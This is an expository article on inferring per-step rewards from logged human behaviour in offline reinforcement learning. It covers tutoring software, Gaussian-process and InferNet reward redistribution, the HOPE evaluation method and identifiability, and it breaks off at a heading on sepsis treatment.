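# Inferring Rewards from Records of Human Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning

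## Why records of people rarely contain the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, numbers that measure how good its actions were. In a board game the reward is easy to supply because the rules determine who won. Records of people rarely contain such a measure. A hospital database lists drugs and blood pressures, and a tutoring program's log lists questions, hints and answers, but neither records how much each step helped the patient or student. Researchers who want to learn from such records have to infer the reward from what the records contain, and every method they use assumes something about what people value or how they respond.

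### One tutoring session

A program that teaches probability to one student has some information about her before each problem: her recent answers, her time per step and the hints she requested. This information is the situation, which most papers call the state and write as $s$. The program then takes an action $a$. The tutor that Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues studied in *HOPE* (2023) has three possible actions: it can have the student solve the next problem alone, have the student study a solution, or work the problem out with the student. A policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The immediate reward $r$ is a number for how good one action was at the step where the program took it.

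A good session is more than a good first step, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

Here $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward for each step is the number of points it adds to what the student would score on a test taken right after it. A worked solution adds 2 points, a problem she tries alone and gives up on subtracts 1, and a problem solved jointly adds 4. With $\gamma=0.9$ the return is $2+0.9\times(-1)+0.81\times 4=4.34$; without discounting it would be 5. These rewards are invented because no ordinary tutoring log contains them.

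Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over everything that might happen when the policy is in charge. Many algorithms get there through the action value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

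where $s'$ is the next situation. In words, the value of an action is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best thing to do next. The failed problem in the example could therefore still have been the right choice, if failing alone was what made the joint work so productive. Working out which earlier choice deserves the credit for a later result is the credit-assignment problem, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) calls it the central difficulty of reinforcement learning.

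### Learning from sessions that are already over

A program can lose a million games of chess while it learns, but mistakes at that rate in medicine would kill patients, and Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to let a partly trained policy treat anyone. Simulation is a weak substitute. *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* (2019) points out that nobody understands learning or disease well enough to build an accurate simulated student or patient. This leaves offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from logged data alone (records of past situations, actions and outcomes), without trying new actions. The policy that doctors, teachers or an older version of the software followed when the data were recorded is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$.

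Offline learning is hard even when every reward is recorded. The new policy is useful only if it acts differently from the old one, but the log only records what happened under the old one. A mistake can take the new policy into situations that the log hardly covers, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

Before anyone uses the new policy, somebody has to estimate how well it would do. This is off-policy evaluation, and the classic tool for it is importance weighting: count each old session according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce it. The weight of a session is

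$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the old tutor chose "study" or "solve" with equal probability, while the new policy picks "study" with probability 0.8 in every situation. The log contains two sessions of two steps each, and we ignore discounting for simplicity.

| Session | Actions | Return | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | study, study | 6 | (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56 |
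| B | solve, solve | 2 | (0.2/0.5)² = 0.16 |

The plain estimate averages weight times return, giving $(2.56\times6+0.16\times2)/2=7.84$, which is higher than either return in the log. This estimator is unbiased, so it is right on average over many possible logs, but it can be far off in any one of them. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions gives $15.68/2.72\approx5.76$. This weighted version has a small bias and usually much less variance. Both versions become less reliable as sessions get longer. In sessions of ten decisions, with the same probabilities, an all-study session would have $4^{10}$ (about a million) times the weight of an all-solve one, so the estimate may depend on a handful of students. If the old tutor never took some action that the new policy favours, weighting can't help, because the log contains no examples of that action.

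Immediate rewards improve the estimate. What the student gained at step one cannot depend on what the tutor did at step two, so the first reward needs only the first ratio. If session A earned 2 and then 4, its contribution becomes $1.6\times2+2.56\times4=13.44$ instead of 15.36. A log with only final totals still allows a rough evaluation but not this refinement, and a log without any outcome allows neither.

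### Four gaps in the data

The most common gap in records of teaching and medicine is the lack of a reward for each step. The outcome, such as a test score or a discharge from hospital, comes late and provides only an aggregate reward, one number for the whole sequence of steps. *Smart Imitator*, a paper on learning from imperfect clinical decisions, says that health-care studies have mostly used survival or death as the outcome, so a long series of treatment decisions shares one number.

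In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) collected data with both an immediate outcome and a delayed one. They asked 142 people to choose exercise plans for fictitious clients, with different kinds of help from an AI. The researchers could tell immediately whether an answer was right, but they could measure learning only on later questions answered without help, so they credited each earlier piece of help with the later result on the same concept. In two follow-up experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policies trained for accuracy reliably raised accuracy. The policy trained for learning beat the accuracy policy on learning only in the smaller experiment, and only among people who were less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers attribute this partly to the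 weakness of the learning signal and partly to the lack of any kind of help that teaches reliably, but their design cannot separate the two explanations.

In other records the outcome that matters is scarce or absent, and a proxy reward, something easier to log, stands in for it. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) lists clicks and viewing time in place of ratings or purchases, and short-term medical indicators in place of survival. According to the paper, learning only from the few cases with the true outcome gives noisy results, while learning from the plentiful proxies gives biased ones, because nobody can test whether a given mixture of proxies matches the outcome. Its method uses the proxies to predict the outcome and the cases with a known outcome to correct the predictions. The method assumes that the chance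 of seeing the outcome depends only on the situation, so that, for example, viewers in the same situation are equally likely to leave a rating whether they loved the film or hated it.

Often the outcome is known only for the people who answered, who differ from the rest. Statisticians call missing data "nonignorable" when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. Experts classify the same gap differently. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) gives missed follow-ups as an example of harmless, random absence, whereas Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, expect patients with worsening symptoms to skip questionnaires more often. The second view seems the safer default for a chronic illness. In advertising the bias can run the other way, because a large purchase may begin on a phone and end on a desktop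 computer, which breaks the link to the advertisement, while failures to buy are all recorded.

A small calculation shows the damage and one repair. Of 100 patients, 50 improve (reward $+1$) and 50 get worse (reward $-1$), so the true average is 0. Forty of the improved answer the questionnaire and twenty of the others do, and the average among those who answer is $20/60\approx0.33$. A mediocre treatment now looks helpful. But the hospital also has a later blood test for everybody. Among those who answered, say, the test is normal for 80% of the improved and 30% of the others. Wei and colleagues look for a score for each test result that gives back the right reward on average:

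$$0.8\,b_{\text{normal}}+0.2\,b_{\text{abnormal}}=1,\qquad 0.3\,b_{\text{normal}}+0.7\,b_{\text{abnormal}}=-1$$

The solution is $1.8$ for a normal test and $-2.2$ for an abnormal one. If the same percentages hold among the 40 patients who skipped the questionnaire, 17 of them have normal tests and 23 have abnormal ones, and their scores add up to $-20$. The known rewards add up to $+20$, so the average is again 0. The correction depends on the percentages being the same. Patients who skip the questionnaire may also skip their tablets. Their blood tests would then mean something different, and the correction would be wrong.

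In the last kind of gap, the record contains reactions but no scores. For example, a user of a chat assistant rephrases her question, or a student sighs and scrolls back. These reactions partly reflect how good the last action was, but unlike with a proxy, there is no agreement on whether more of them is better or worse. More purchases are better for a shop, but a second question from the same user could be a sign of interest or of a bad first answer.

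### Why nobody wrote the reward down

A student's learning and a patient's illness are hidden states. A correct answer is evidence that a student understands, but she may have guessed, and a patient's blood pressure may be normal only because of a drug the patient still depends on. Such a setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the program receives observations that depend on the true state but don't reveal it. Even a teacher watching the student would have trouble putting a number on each step.

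Even a good measurement taken at the time can mislead, because short-term gains may not last. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students access to AI tutors. Practice grades rose by 48% with a plain chat interface and by 127% with a version built to protect learning. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the plain version scored 17% below those who never had access. The safeguards in the other version largely prevented this harm. A reward based on practice grades would have ranked the plain tool above no tool, even though students learned less with it.

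Records also tend to lack rewards because people keep them for other purposes. A nurse charts a dose so that the next nurse does not repeat it, a clerk enters a code so that the insurer pays, and a teacher keeps marks in order to grade. None of them needs to know how much a single action helped. Wei and colleagues name sparse and irregular record-keeping as one reason why rewards are missing. In their example, laboratory results and visits are still recorded, but the patient's own account of her quality of life is missing.

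### A missing number is not a zero

Entering zeros for all the steps before the final score is correct only if those steps brought no reward. This is roughly true for a mouse in a maze, which gets next to nothing until it finds the food. Researchers call such a reward sparse. The student in the example did gain 2 points, lose 1 and gain 4, but nobody measured these changes, so writing 0, 0, 5 would put three false entries into the data.

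How much this matters depends on the discounting and on the amount of data. With $\gamma=1$, moving the reward to the end leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so the best policy is still the same. With $\gamma=0.9$, the session's return drops from 4.34 to 4.05, and the ranking of sessions can change. For example, a session that earns 5 points at the first step and nothing more has a true return of 5, while one that earns 5.5 at the third step has a return of 4.46. Moving both totals to the end lowers the first session's return to 4.05, below the second's.

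When data is limited, it is also harder for the learner to work out from totals alone which steps earned the reward. *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* tested this on nine games whose step rewards were available. It added up each game's rewards into one final total, then estimated the step rewards from the totals. In seven of the nine games, the policy trained on estimated rewards did at least as well as one trained on the real rewards, and it clearly beat the policy trained on the final total.

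Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, illustrate the same distinction with a corridor that has a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees a coin's reward only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. Without the button it still receives the reward but can't observe it, so the best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button. A common type of learner, which assumes that anything untested is excellent until shown otherwise, keeps taking the small coin because that coin is nearer and nothing ever corrects the assumption. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which a human supervisor who hands out rewards leaves the room but the task stays the same. An offline learner is worse off than the agent in the corridor because it has only old records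 and can't take an action to reveal the reward.

### Four ways to fill the gap

When nobody recorded the reward, researchers can use an estimate, called an inferred reward, in its place. They have four main ways to produce one, apart from statistical corrections for people who did not answer.

Reward redistribution splits an aggregate reward into immediate rewards for each step, usually by fitting a function whose step values add up to the final outcome. Gao and colleagues do this with test scores. The method assumes that a person's progress is the sum of gains and losses at each step, and that people with similar records benefit similarly from the same action.

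Another approach is to build the reward by hand from quantities in the record. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), a study of when to give students access to generative AI, the reward has five terms: a large bonus for finishing a task, a small penalty for each unit of time, and three terms drawn from theories of how students learn. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* rewards waiting when a patient's MELD score, a measure of liver disease severity, improves. It also gives a bonus for passing over an organ that later failed in someone else or was never used, stating the assumption that such organs are worse on average. Rewards for sepsis treatment are often similar. This method makes the strong assumption that its designers know which recorded changes leave a person better off and how to weigh those changes against each other. The time penalty,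 for example, treats faster students as better taught, but FutureEd has reported on a June 2026 working paper whose title, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", suggests that students can finish sooner and learn less.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of choices, such as those of doctors or students, and looks for a reward under which those choices make sense. It assumes that people choose in line with their goals, apart from errors of a kind the model can describe. Even under this assumption, many rewards usually fit the record. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any record because it makes all behaviour equally good. Identifiability is the question of whether the data and the assumptions leave only one reward, or one set of equivalent rewards.

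Finally, an algorithm can try to learn what a person's reaction, such as a rephrased question or a frown, implies about the action before it. This assumes that reactions depend on how good the action was for the person, and that this dependence is regular enough to learn without any scores.

Where such an assumption fails, the result is reward misspecification, a difference between the reward used in training and the goal it is meant to express. This may or may not make the learned policy worse. If all sessions are the same length and every reward is one point too high, the best policy is unchanged. But an error that favours one action over another can change the policy, and mathematical bounds on the loss depend on errors of this kind.

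## Tutoring software and step rewards inferred from test scores

Between 2019 and 2023, a group at North Carolina State University published three methods that turn a final outcome, such as a test score, into rewards for individual steps. One of the group's tutoring programs is a convenient example of this reward redistribution because every student gets the same problems and takes the same two tests, and every session contains the same number of decisions.

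### Ten decisions and two tests

The program teaches probability to computer science undergraduates. A student reads a textbook chapter, takes a pre-test of 14 problems, works through ten training problems and then takes a post-test of 20 problems, 14 of which closely match those in the pre-test. Before each training problem, the program chooses one of three actions: solve, study or work together. Its description of the student's situation has 142 entries.

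Three options at ten points make $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible sequences. Gao and colleagues had logs from 1,307 students over seven semesters, so at least 97% of the possible sequences never occurred. The only reward is the learning gain between the two tests, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{post}-\text{pre}}{\sqrt{1-\text{pre}}}$$

A student who goes from 0.64 to 0.82 has a gain of $0.18/0.6=0.3$. One who goes from 0.19 to 0.46 has the same gain, $0.27/0.9=0.3$, although her score rose by 50% more. The formula weights progress more heavily near the top of the scale, where there is less room to improve. So even the outcome that the researchers recorded depends on a judgement about whose progress counts for more.

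### Spreading a score with a Gaussian process

The method in *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* starts with a guess about every step reward and corrects the guesses to fit the recorded totals. The list $r$ contains the unknown step rewards from all sessions. The initial guess gives each entry an average $\mu$, for instance zero, and uses a table $C$ of how closely the rewards of any two steps should resemble each other. $C$ would have a high value for two steps in which different students study a solution after three wrong answers. If the rewards are assumed to follow a joint bell curve, the model is a Gaussian process.

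The recorded totals $R$ then enter as noisy sums, $R=Dr+\varepsilon$. Each row of $D$ selects the steps of one session and discounts them, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Standard rules of probability give the corrected estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid R]=\mu+CD^{\top}\left(DCD^{\top}+\sigma^2I\right)^{-1}(R-D\mu)$$

The last bracket is the difference between the recorded totals and the totals that the guess implied. The inverse matrix shrinks differences that noise could explain, and $CD^{\top}$ spreads what remains over the steps, including similar steps in other sessions.

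In an example with two undiscounted sessions, one student studies a solution and then works jointly with the tutor, for a total of 6 points. Another studies a solution and then solves a problem alone, for a total of 0. The initial guess for the reward of each kind of step is 0 with variance 1, and studying is assumed to be worth the same to both students. With almost no noise, the method gives 2 points to studying, 4 to joint work and $-2$ to solving alone. Rewards of 5, 1 and $-5$ would fit the totals equally well, but the method gives the first set because its initial guess makes rewards near 0 more likely. If the test scores have a noise variance of 1, the estimates shrink to 1.5, 2.25 and $-0.75$, because some of the 6 points may have been luck.

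The researchers tested the method on a GridWorld, a small simulated maze where an agent picks up rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ on its way to an exit. The error in the estimated step rewards fell as the log grew to about 100 runs, then levelled off, at 0.14 for rewards that depend only on the agent's position. They attribute the remaining error to positions where only one action was available. The agent always passed through these positions in the same way, so more data could not show which step had earned the reward.

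The detailed results on Atari video games are more modest than the summary of seven successes in nine games. The policy trained on estimated rewards came close to the one trained on real rewards in five of the eight Atari games, but did poorly on Alien and Chopper Command. The researchers suspect that 200,000 steps of random play were too few to learn from in Chopper Command.

The classroom trials were a harder test and used a different program from the same line of work. This program, a logic tutor, chooses between showing a worked example and setting a problem. The researchers trained policies on 786 logs, averaging more than 19 decisions each. In spring 2018 they compared a policy trained on delayed rewards with random choices, and in the autumn they did the same with one trained on inferred rewards. Neither policy beat random choice on any measure of learning, although the value estimates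 computed from the logs had looked good for both.

In the autumn trial, the students who started with more knowledge did better under the inferred-reward policy than under random choice ($p=0.024$). The researchers made this comparison, of 20 students with 22, after the overall comparison had shown no significant difference. No trial compared the two learned policies directly. The paper's statement that inferred rewards outperformed delayed ones in e-learning therefore rests mainly on estimates from logs and on one small subgroup. The National Science Foundation's record for *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* lists a related study in which the best policy trained on Gaussian-process rewards did beat random choice, again mostly for students with high pre-test scores.

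### InferNet

The Gaussian-process calculation becomes slow as the data grows, since doubling the number of sessions multiplies the work by about eight. Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, replaced it with a neural network $f$ that takes one situation and one action and outputs one reward. Training minimises the squared gap between the final reward and the sum of the predicted step rewards:

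$$L(\theta)=\Big(R-\sum_{t}f(s_t,a_t\mid\theta)\Big)^2$$

$\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. If the final reward is 5 and the network predicts 1, 1 and 1 for three steps, the loss is $(5-3)^2=4$, and training raises all three predictions. The predictions can come to differ only because the same kinds of steps occur in other sessions with other totals. The network has no memory, so it predicts the same reward for a worked solution after a failed attempt as after a success, unless the description of the situation records the difference.

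In a 14-by-7 GridWorld, an ordinary learning algorithm that received only the final total did no better than random movement. With InferNet's rewards, it did as well as with the real step rewards. Learning from a fixed log took about 150 runs with rewards from either InferNet or the Gaussian process, but only 10 with the real ones. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the error of the Gaussian-process estimates rose from 0.15 to 0.5, while InferNet's rose only from 0.13 to 0.2.

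Sanz Ausin and colleagues also compared scores on 40 Atari games. Training on InferNet's rewards beat training on the final total alone in 32 games and matched or beat training on the real step rewards in 8, but it failed badly in some games.

| Game | Real step rewards | InferNet | Final total only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 93 | 83 | 40 |
| Centipede | 1,500 | 1,300 | 370 |
| Berzerk | 150 | 900 | 125 |
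| Road Runner | 10,000 | 330 | 500 |
| Private Eye | 1,200 | 600 | 700 |
| Alien | 475 | 121 | 140 |
| Bank Heist | 185 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Boxing | 10 | −26 | −26 |
| Pong | 19.5 | −20.8 | −17 |

In Pong, where the worst possible score is $-21$, the agent lost nearly every point. A likely reason is that a beginner always loses by about the same margin. If the total scores hardly differ, they contain almost no information about which steps were good. A course where every student gained about the same amount would have the same problem.

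Noise also changed the results on Atari. With noisy rewards, InferNet matched or beat the "real" step rewards on 23 games, mostly because the agents trained on the noisy step rewards got much worse. In Kung-Fu Master their score fell from 2,765 to 30, while InferNet's rose from 1,350 to 1,530. The network fits one function to many sessions, which probably averages out much of the noise. Some of the scores also look like luck, because noise should not help as much as it seemed to in Freeway, where the agent trained on the final total improved from 3.4 to 20.7.

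InferNet treats each step as a separate quantity, and Xiao and Yu (2026) object to this in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*. They return to a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of similar steps rise and fall together, and show that the squared-error loss is the special case where steps are unrelated and there is no noise. They call this the first use of Gaussian processes for reward redistribution, although the tutoring group had used one in 2019. On four simulated robots, the method learned faster than a uniform split of the total and an earlier method that fits random pieces of each run. The smoothest formula for similarity did best on three robots but worst on the fourth, a walking robot whose rewards may change abruptly. Xiao and Yu say they chose these four robots because not every standard test suits the method. Nobody knows whether the benefit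 of a hint varies smoothly with a student's situation, so a tutor's designer would have little guidance in picking a formula.

### Two reward tables for one log

A good fit to the totals does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose each session has two steps, and the log contains only students who studied at both steps, with a total of 1, and students who solved at both steps, with a total of 0. Two different reward tables fit this log perfectly.

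| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Study at step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Study at step 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve at step 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Solve at step 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total for study, study (logged)** | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for solve, solve (logged)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for study, solve (never tried)** | 1 | −1 |
| **Total for solve, study (never tried)** | 0 | 2 |

InferNet's loss is zero for both tables. A learner that uses Table A will have students study first and will rate the options for the second step equally. A learner that uses Table B will have students solve and then study, a sequence that does not appear in the log, and will predict a result twice as high as the best one recorded.

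*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that are equally compatible with the data. Here, the set includes every reward that makes studying worth $a$ at step 1 and $1-a$ at step 2, and solving worth $b$ at step 1 and $-b$ at step 2, where $a$ and $b$ can be any numbers. The sequence solve-then-study is worth $1+b-a$, so it is worth more than every sequence in the log whenever $b$ is larger than $a$, but the log contains no information about whether it is.

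In practice the prior, not the data, breaks the tie. A Gaussian process with identical, independent priors on all four entries splits the credit evenly, giving 0.5 to each study step and 0 to each solve step, so studying twice gets the highest total. This answer is cautious, but the caution comes from the prior, which favours small values. If trying a problem alone first did prepare students to learn from a solution, the method would miss that benefit.

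RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) splits the same total differently. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains that RUDDER trains a network to predict the final outcome from each partial session, then rewards each step with the change in the prediction. If the two kinds of session are equally common, the prediction starts at 0.5. It rises to 1 if the first action is "study" and falls to 0 if it is "solve", and the second step doesn't change it. Step 1 gets all the credit because the first action in this log reveals the second, even if all the learning came from the second problem.

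More varied data removes the problem. If some students had solved and then studied, for a total of 0.4, then $b-a=-0.6$, and study-then-solve must be worth 0.6. One could still add some amount to both actions at step 1 and subtract it from both at step 2, but this changes no total and no preference. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the exact returns of all possible sequences from the start determine the reward, except for steps that can never occur and for "potential shaping". Potential shaping adds a value on entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving, which never changes which policy is best. The harmful ambiguity therefore comes from the sequences missing from the log.

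No log contains every sequence, and fortunately a learner does not need them all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied exactly the InferNet recipe of fitting step rewards to totals by least squares. For a log of $N$ sessions with $H$ steps each, they bound the error in a new policy's estimated value by a quantity proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

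where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage: how many times more often the new policy takes some action in some situation than the old policy did. The surprising part is that $C$ refers to single steps. Compare a policy of always studying with a tutor that picks each of three options at random. The new policy produces the all-study session 59,049 times as often. For single steps the ratio would be only 3 if the tutor's choices had no effect on the situations students get into, and it is somewhat larger because they do.

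The proof depends on sessions mixing different first and second halves. Suppose the estimate is too high in the first half of a session and too low by the same amount in the second, so the total is correct. If students who reach the same midpoint continue in different ways, some sessions will combine the first error with a second half that doesn't cancel it, and their estimated totals will be wrong. This requires a behaviour policy that chooses actions based only on the current situation. The two-table log violates this condition because every student who studied the first time also studied the second time.

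In the first six semesters of the North Carolina logs, the tutor picked its actions at random, although Gao and colleagues call this an expert policy. This makes the logs more informative, because random choices break up the kind of habit that makes Table B possible. A human teacher who always follows a failed problem with a worked solution would leave much less informative records. The theorem also assumes that the recorded situation includes everything relevant to what happens next, but 142 measurements of clicks, times and answers may not show what a student understands.

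Learning from totals alone can also require more data. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fits step rewards to totals and subtracts a penalty from each estimate that grows with its uncertainty, so that the learner avoids actions whose value is poorly known. Under simplifying assumptions, its bound on the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to $H^3/\sqrt{N}$, compared with $H^2/\sqrt{N}$ when every step's reward is recorded. For a tutor with $H = 10$ steps, the extra factor of $H$ means 100 times as many sessions for the same guarantee. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual difference may be smaller, but this would be hard to test in a course with 1,307 students in seven semesters.

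Step rewards are easier to estimate with simulators or language models, because researchers can return to the same midpoint many times and see how each continuation ends. They can't do this with a student, who would remember the earlier attempts. Jia and colleagues prove that when such restarts are possible, a useful step reward is the advantage, meaning how much better an action does than the average action of some fixed policy in the same situation. If the step reward is the action value instead, the learner can end up with a worse policy. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's idea to models that reason in writing, giving separate credit to segments of the text.

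### When the timing of a reward matters

With discounting, a redistribution that gets every total right can still reverse a ranking, just as moving rewards to the end of a session can. Suppose studying twice has a total reward of 1 and solving twice has a total of 0.95. If the redistribution places the whole reward for studying at step 2 and the whole reward for solving at step 1, then with $\gamma=0.9$ studying twice is worth 0.9 and solving twice is worth 0.95, so the learner picks solving twice, even though its total is lower.

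InferNet allows this mistake because its loss adds up the step rewards without discounting, while the agents that use them discount at 0.9 or 0.99. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) has a similar problem. It moves reward to the events that best explain an outcome and keeps the total constant, but the learner may still discount afterwards. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which trains conversational agents, avoids the problem by setting $\gamma=1$. A turn in the conversation receives credit when it raises a running score, and the last turn receives the final outcome minus the credit already given.

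The Gaussian-process method instead discounts rewards inside the sum that it fits. With a discount factor of 0.9, it needs a reward of $1/0.9\approx1.11$ at step 2 to account for a total of 1, and a learner with the same discount factor values the sequence at exactly 1. By the tenth problem the factor is $0.9^9\approx0.39$, so a step that accounts for 0.1 of the learning gain needs a reward of about 0.26. These inflated rewards do no harm in training, but they are not evidence that students learn most at the end of a session.

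Discounting may also explain part of InferNet's success. A game of Freeway lasts about 2,000 steps, and at $\gamma=0.99$ a reward on the last step is discounted to about two billionths of its size when viewed from the first step. An agent that receives only the final total can therefore hardly detect it early in the game. Any method that moves reward to earlier steps will help in such a game, even if it assigns the credit badly. The effect is far smaller over ten decisions, so results from long games may overstate how much redistribution can help a tutor.

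### HOPE: judging a tutor before students use it

Gao and colleagues used inferred step rewards for off-policy evaluation of new tutoring policies. Their method, HOPE (human-centric off-policy evaluation), first fits preliminary step rewards to the learning gains with a squared-error loss like InferNet's, except that it discounts the step rewards before summing them. It then revises some of these rewards, assuming that a log records only part of a student's state and that students in similar states behave similarly.

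The revision applies only to critical observations, the moments when the choice of action seems to matter. HOPE estimates the value of each action from the log and treats a moment as critical if the best and worst actions differ by more than a threshold, which the researchers set at 1.1 for the tutor. For each critical moment, it finds the five sessions with the most similar mix of situations and actions, then picks the most similar moment from each. It replaces the critical moment's preliminary reward with the average of the preliminary rewards at those five moments. If the preliminary reward was 0.30 and the five neighbours have 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.05, the new reward is 0.10. Finally, HOPE adds up each session's discounted rewards and applies weighted importance sampling.

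To test HOPE, the researchers trained three policies on six semesters of logs. In the seventh semester, they ran these and the random "expert" policy with real students, then compared the actual learning gains with the predictions of HOPE, three variants of it and nine established methods. The table shows a selection.

| Method | Average error | Policy ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| HOPE | 0.03 | Policy 1 (correct) |
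| HOPE, reward placed at the end before averaging | 0.06 | Policy 1 (correct) |
| HOPE, averaging at every step | 0.07 | Policy 1 (correct) |
| HOPE, random neighbours | 0.10 | Policy 1 (correct) |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | Policy 2 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.22 | Policy 2 |
| Plain importance sampling | 6.42 | Policy 2 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 18.5 | Policy 3 |

None of the nine established methods identified policy 1 as the best. Five ranked policy 2 first, three ranked policy 3 first, and DualDICE gave all the policies the same value. The first eight also predicted that their top-ranked policy would clearly beat the random tutor, but in the classroom neither policy 2 ($p=0.54$) nor policy 3 ($p=0.84$) did. Policy 1 clearly beat the random tutor, with an average gain of 0.167 against 0.054. HOPE had predicted gains of 0.176 and 0.008, so it identified the best policy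 but overestimated the margin by about half.

This result is much better than the logic tutor's, but it comes from one semester and only four policies, so a random guess would pick the best one a quarter of the time. Policy 1 outperformed the random tutor with a $p$-value of 0.04, but this was one of three such comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the policies differ.

It is also unclear whether HOPE's advantage came from better knowledge of the separate steps. HOPE multiplies each session's summed reward by one weight for the whole session, although immediate rewards would let it weight each reward using only the ratios up to that step. If the preliminary rewards in every session added up exactly to the learning gain and HOPE left them unchanged, its estimate would equal that of weighted importance sampling on the gains themselves, which ranked policy 2 first. The improvement must therefore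 come from sessions where the reconstructed rewards do not add up to the recorded gain. Smoothing is a plausible explanation, since a single test score is noisy and HOPE in effect replaces it with the score expected after a session of that kind. The result for random neighbours fits this explanation, because averaging over unrelated students also removes noise and was enough to identify the best policy. Gao and colleagues instead credit the preliminary rewards, which they consider more informative than a single reward at the end.

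The paper proves that HOPE is consistent, meaning that as the number of students grows, its estimate approaches the expected return computed from the reconstructed rewards. More students will therefore remove the error due to a small sample, but not an error in the reconstruction. If every reconstructed reward is 0.01 too high, the estimate for a ten-step session with $\gamma=0.9$ will be about 0.065 too high, even with a million students. For comparison, the real gap between policy 1 and the runner-up was about 0.08. A constant error like this would not change the ranking, but one that inflates the rewards for some kinds of steps could reverse it.

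### Are there step rewards to recover?

The title *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* claims that the step rewards are real, even though nobody recorded them. The opposite view is that only the post-test counts, so a student's understanding after the fourth problem matters only because it affects the final score. Step rewards would then just be a way of dividing up that score, and any division that adds up to it would be as good as any other, except that an algorithm might learn faster from some than from others.

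Experiments on games can't show which of these views is right, because the designers of Pong and GridWorld programmed a reward for each step, so there were step rewards to recover. The first view holds for students only if their progress is a sum of separate contributions. Xu and colleagues defend the sum with examples such as the fuel a car uses on a trip, the clicks an advertisement collects and the distance a robot runs. Learning seems to add up less neatly than these quantities. A worked solution may teach more after a failed attempt, a second explanation of the same principle may add nothing, and students may lose some of what they gain at the second problem by the tenth.

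The final score can still be written as a sum of step rewards if the state includes the whole history and each step's reward is the change in the expected final score, as in RUDDER. Such a reward always exists, but it depends on the teaching that follows. A failed attempt may be worth a lot if the tutor goes over it next and very little if the tutor moves on. Step rewards calculated under one policy may therefore be wrong when the policy changes.

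The bookkeeping view seems closer to the truth, and it is enough to justify the methods, because feedback for each step can help an algorithm whether or not it corresponds to anything in the student's thinking. One of the tutoring studies in the record for *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* found that immediate rewards led to a more effective policy than delayed ones, but only among students whose learning depended on the policy.

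The difference between the two views matters most when someone reads an inferred reward as a finding about teaching, such as "this hint was worth 0.2". A researcher can estimate such an effect more directly from the random tutor's logs. Because the tutor chose at random which students studied a solution at the fourth problem, the researcher can compare their average learning gain with that of students who solved the problem alone. This comparison needs no redistribution, but the result holds only for students for whom the tutor also chose at random on the other nine problems.

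## Sepsis treatment and rewards built from hospital records

An intensive-care record contains dozens of measurements every few hours, unlike a tutoring log, which contains one outcome per student. Researchers have to decide which of these measurements show that a treatment helped. Sepsis has become a standard test case for that decision, and the North Carolina group also tried InferNet and HOPE on sepsis data.

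### Fluids and vasopressors

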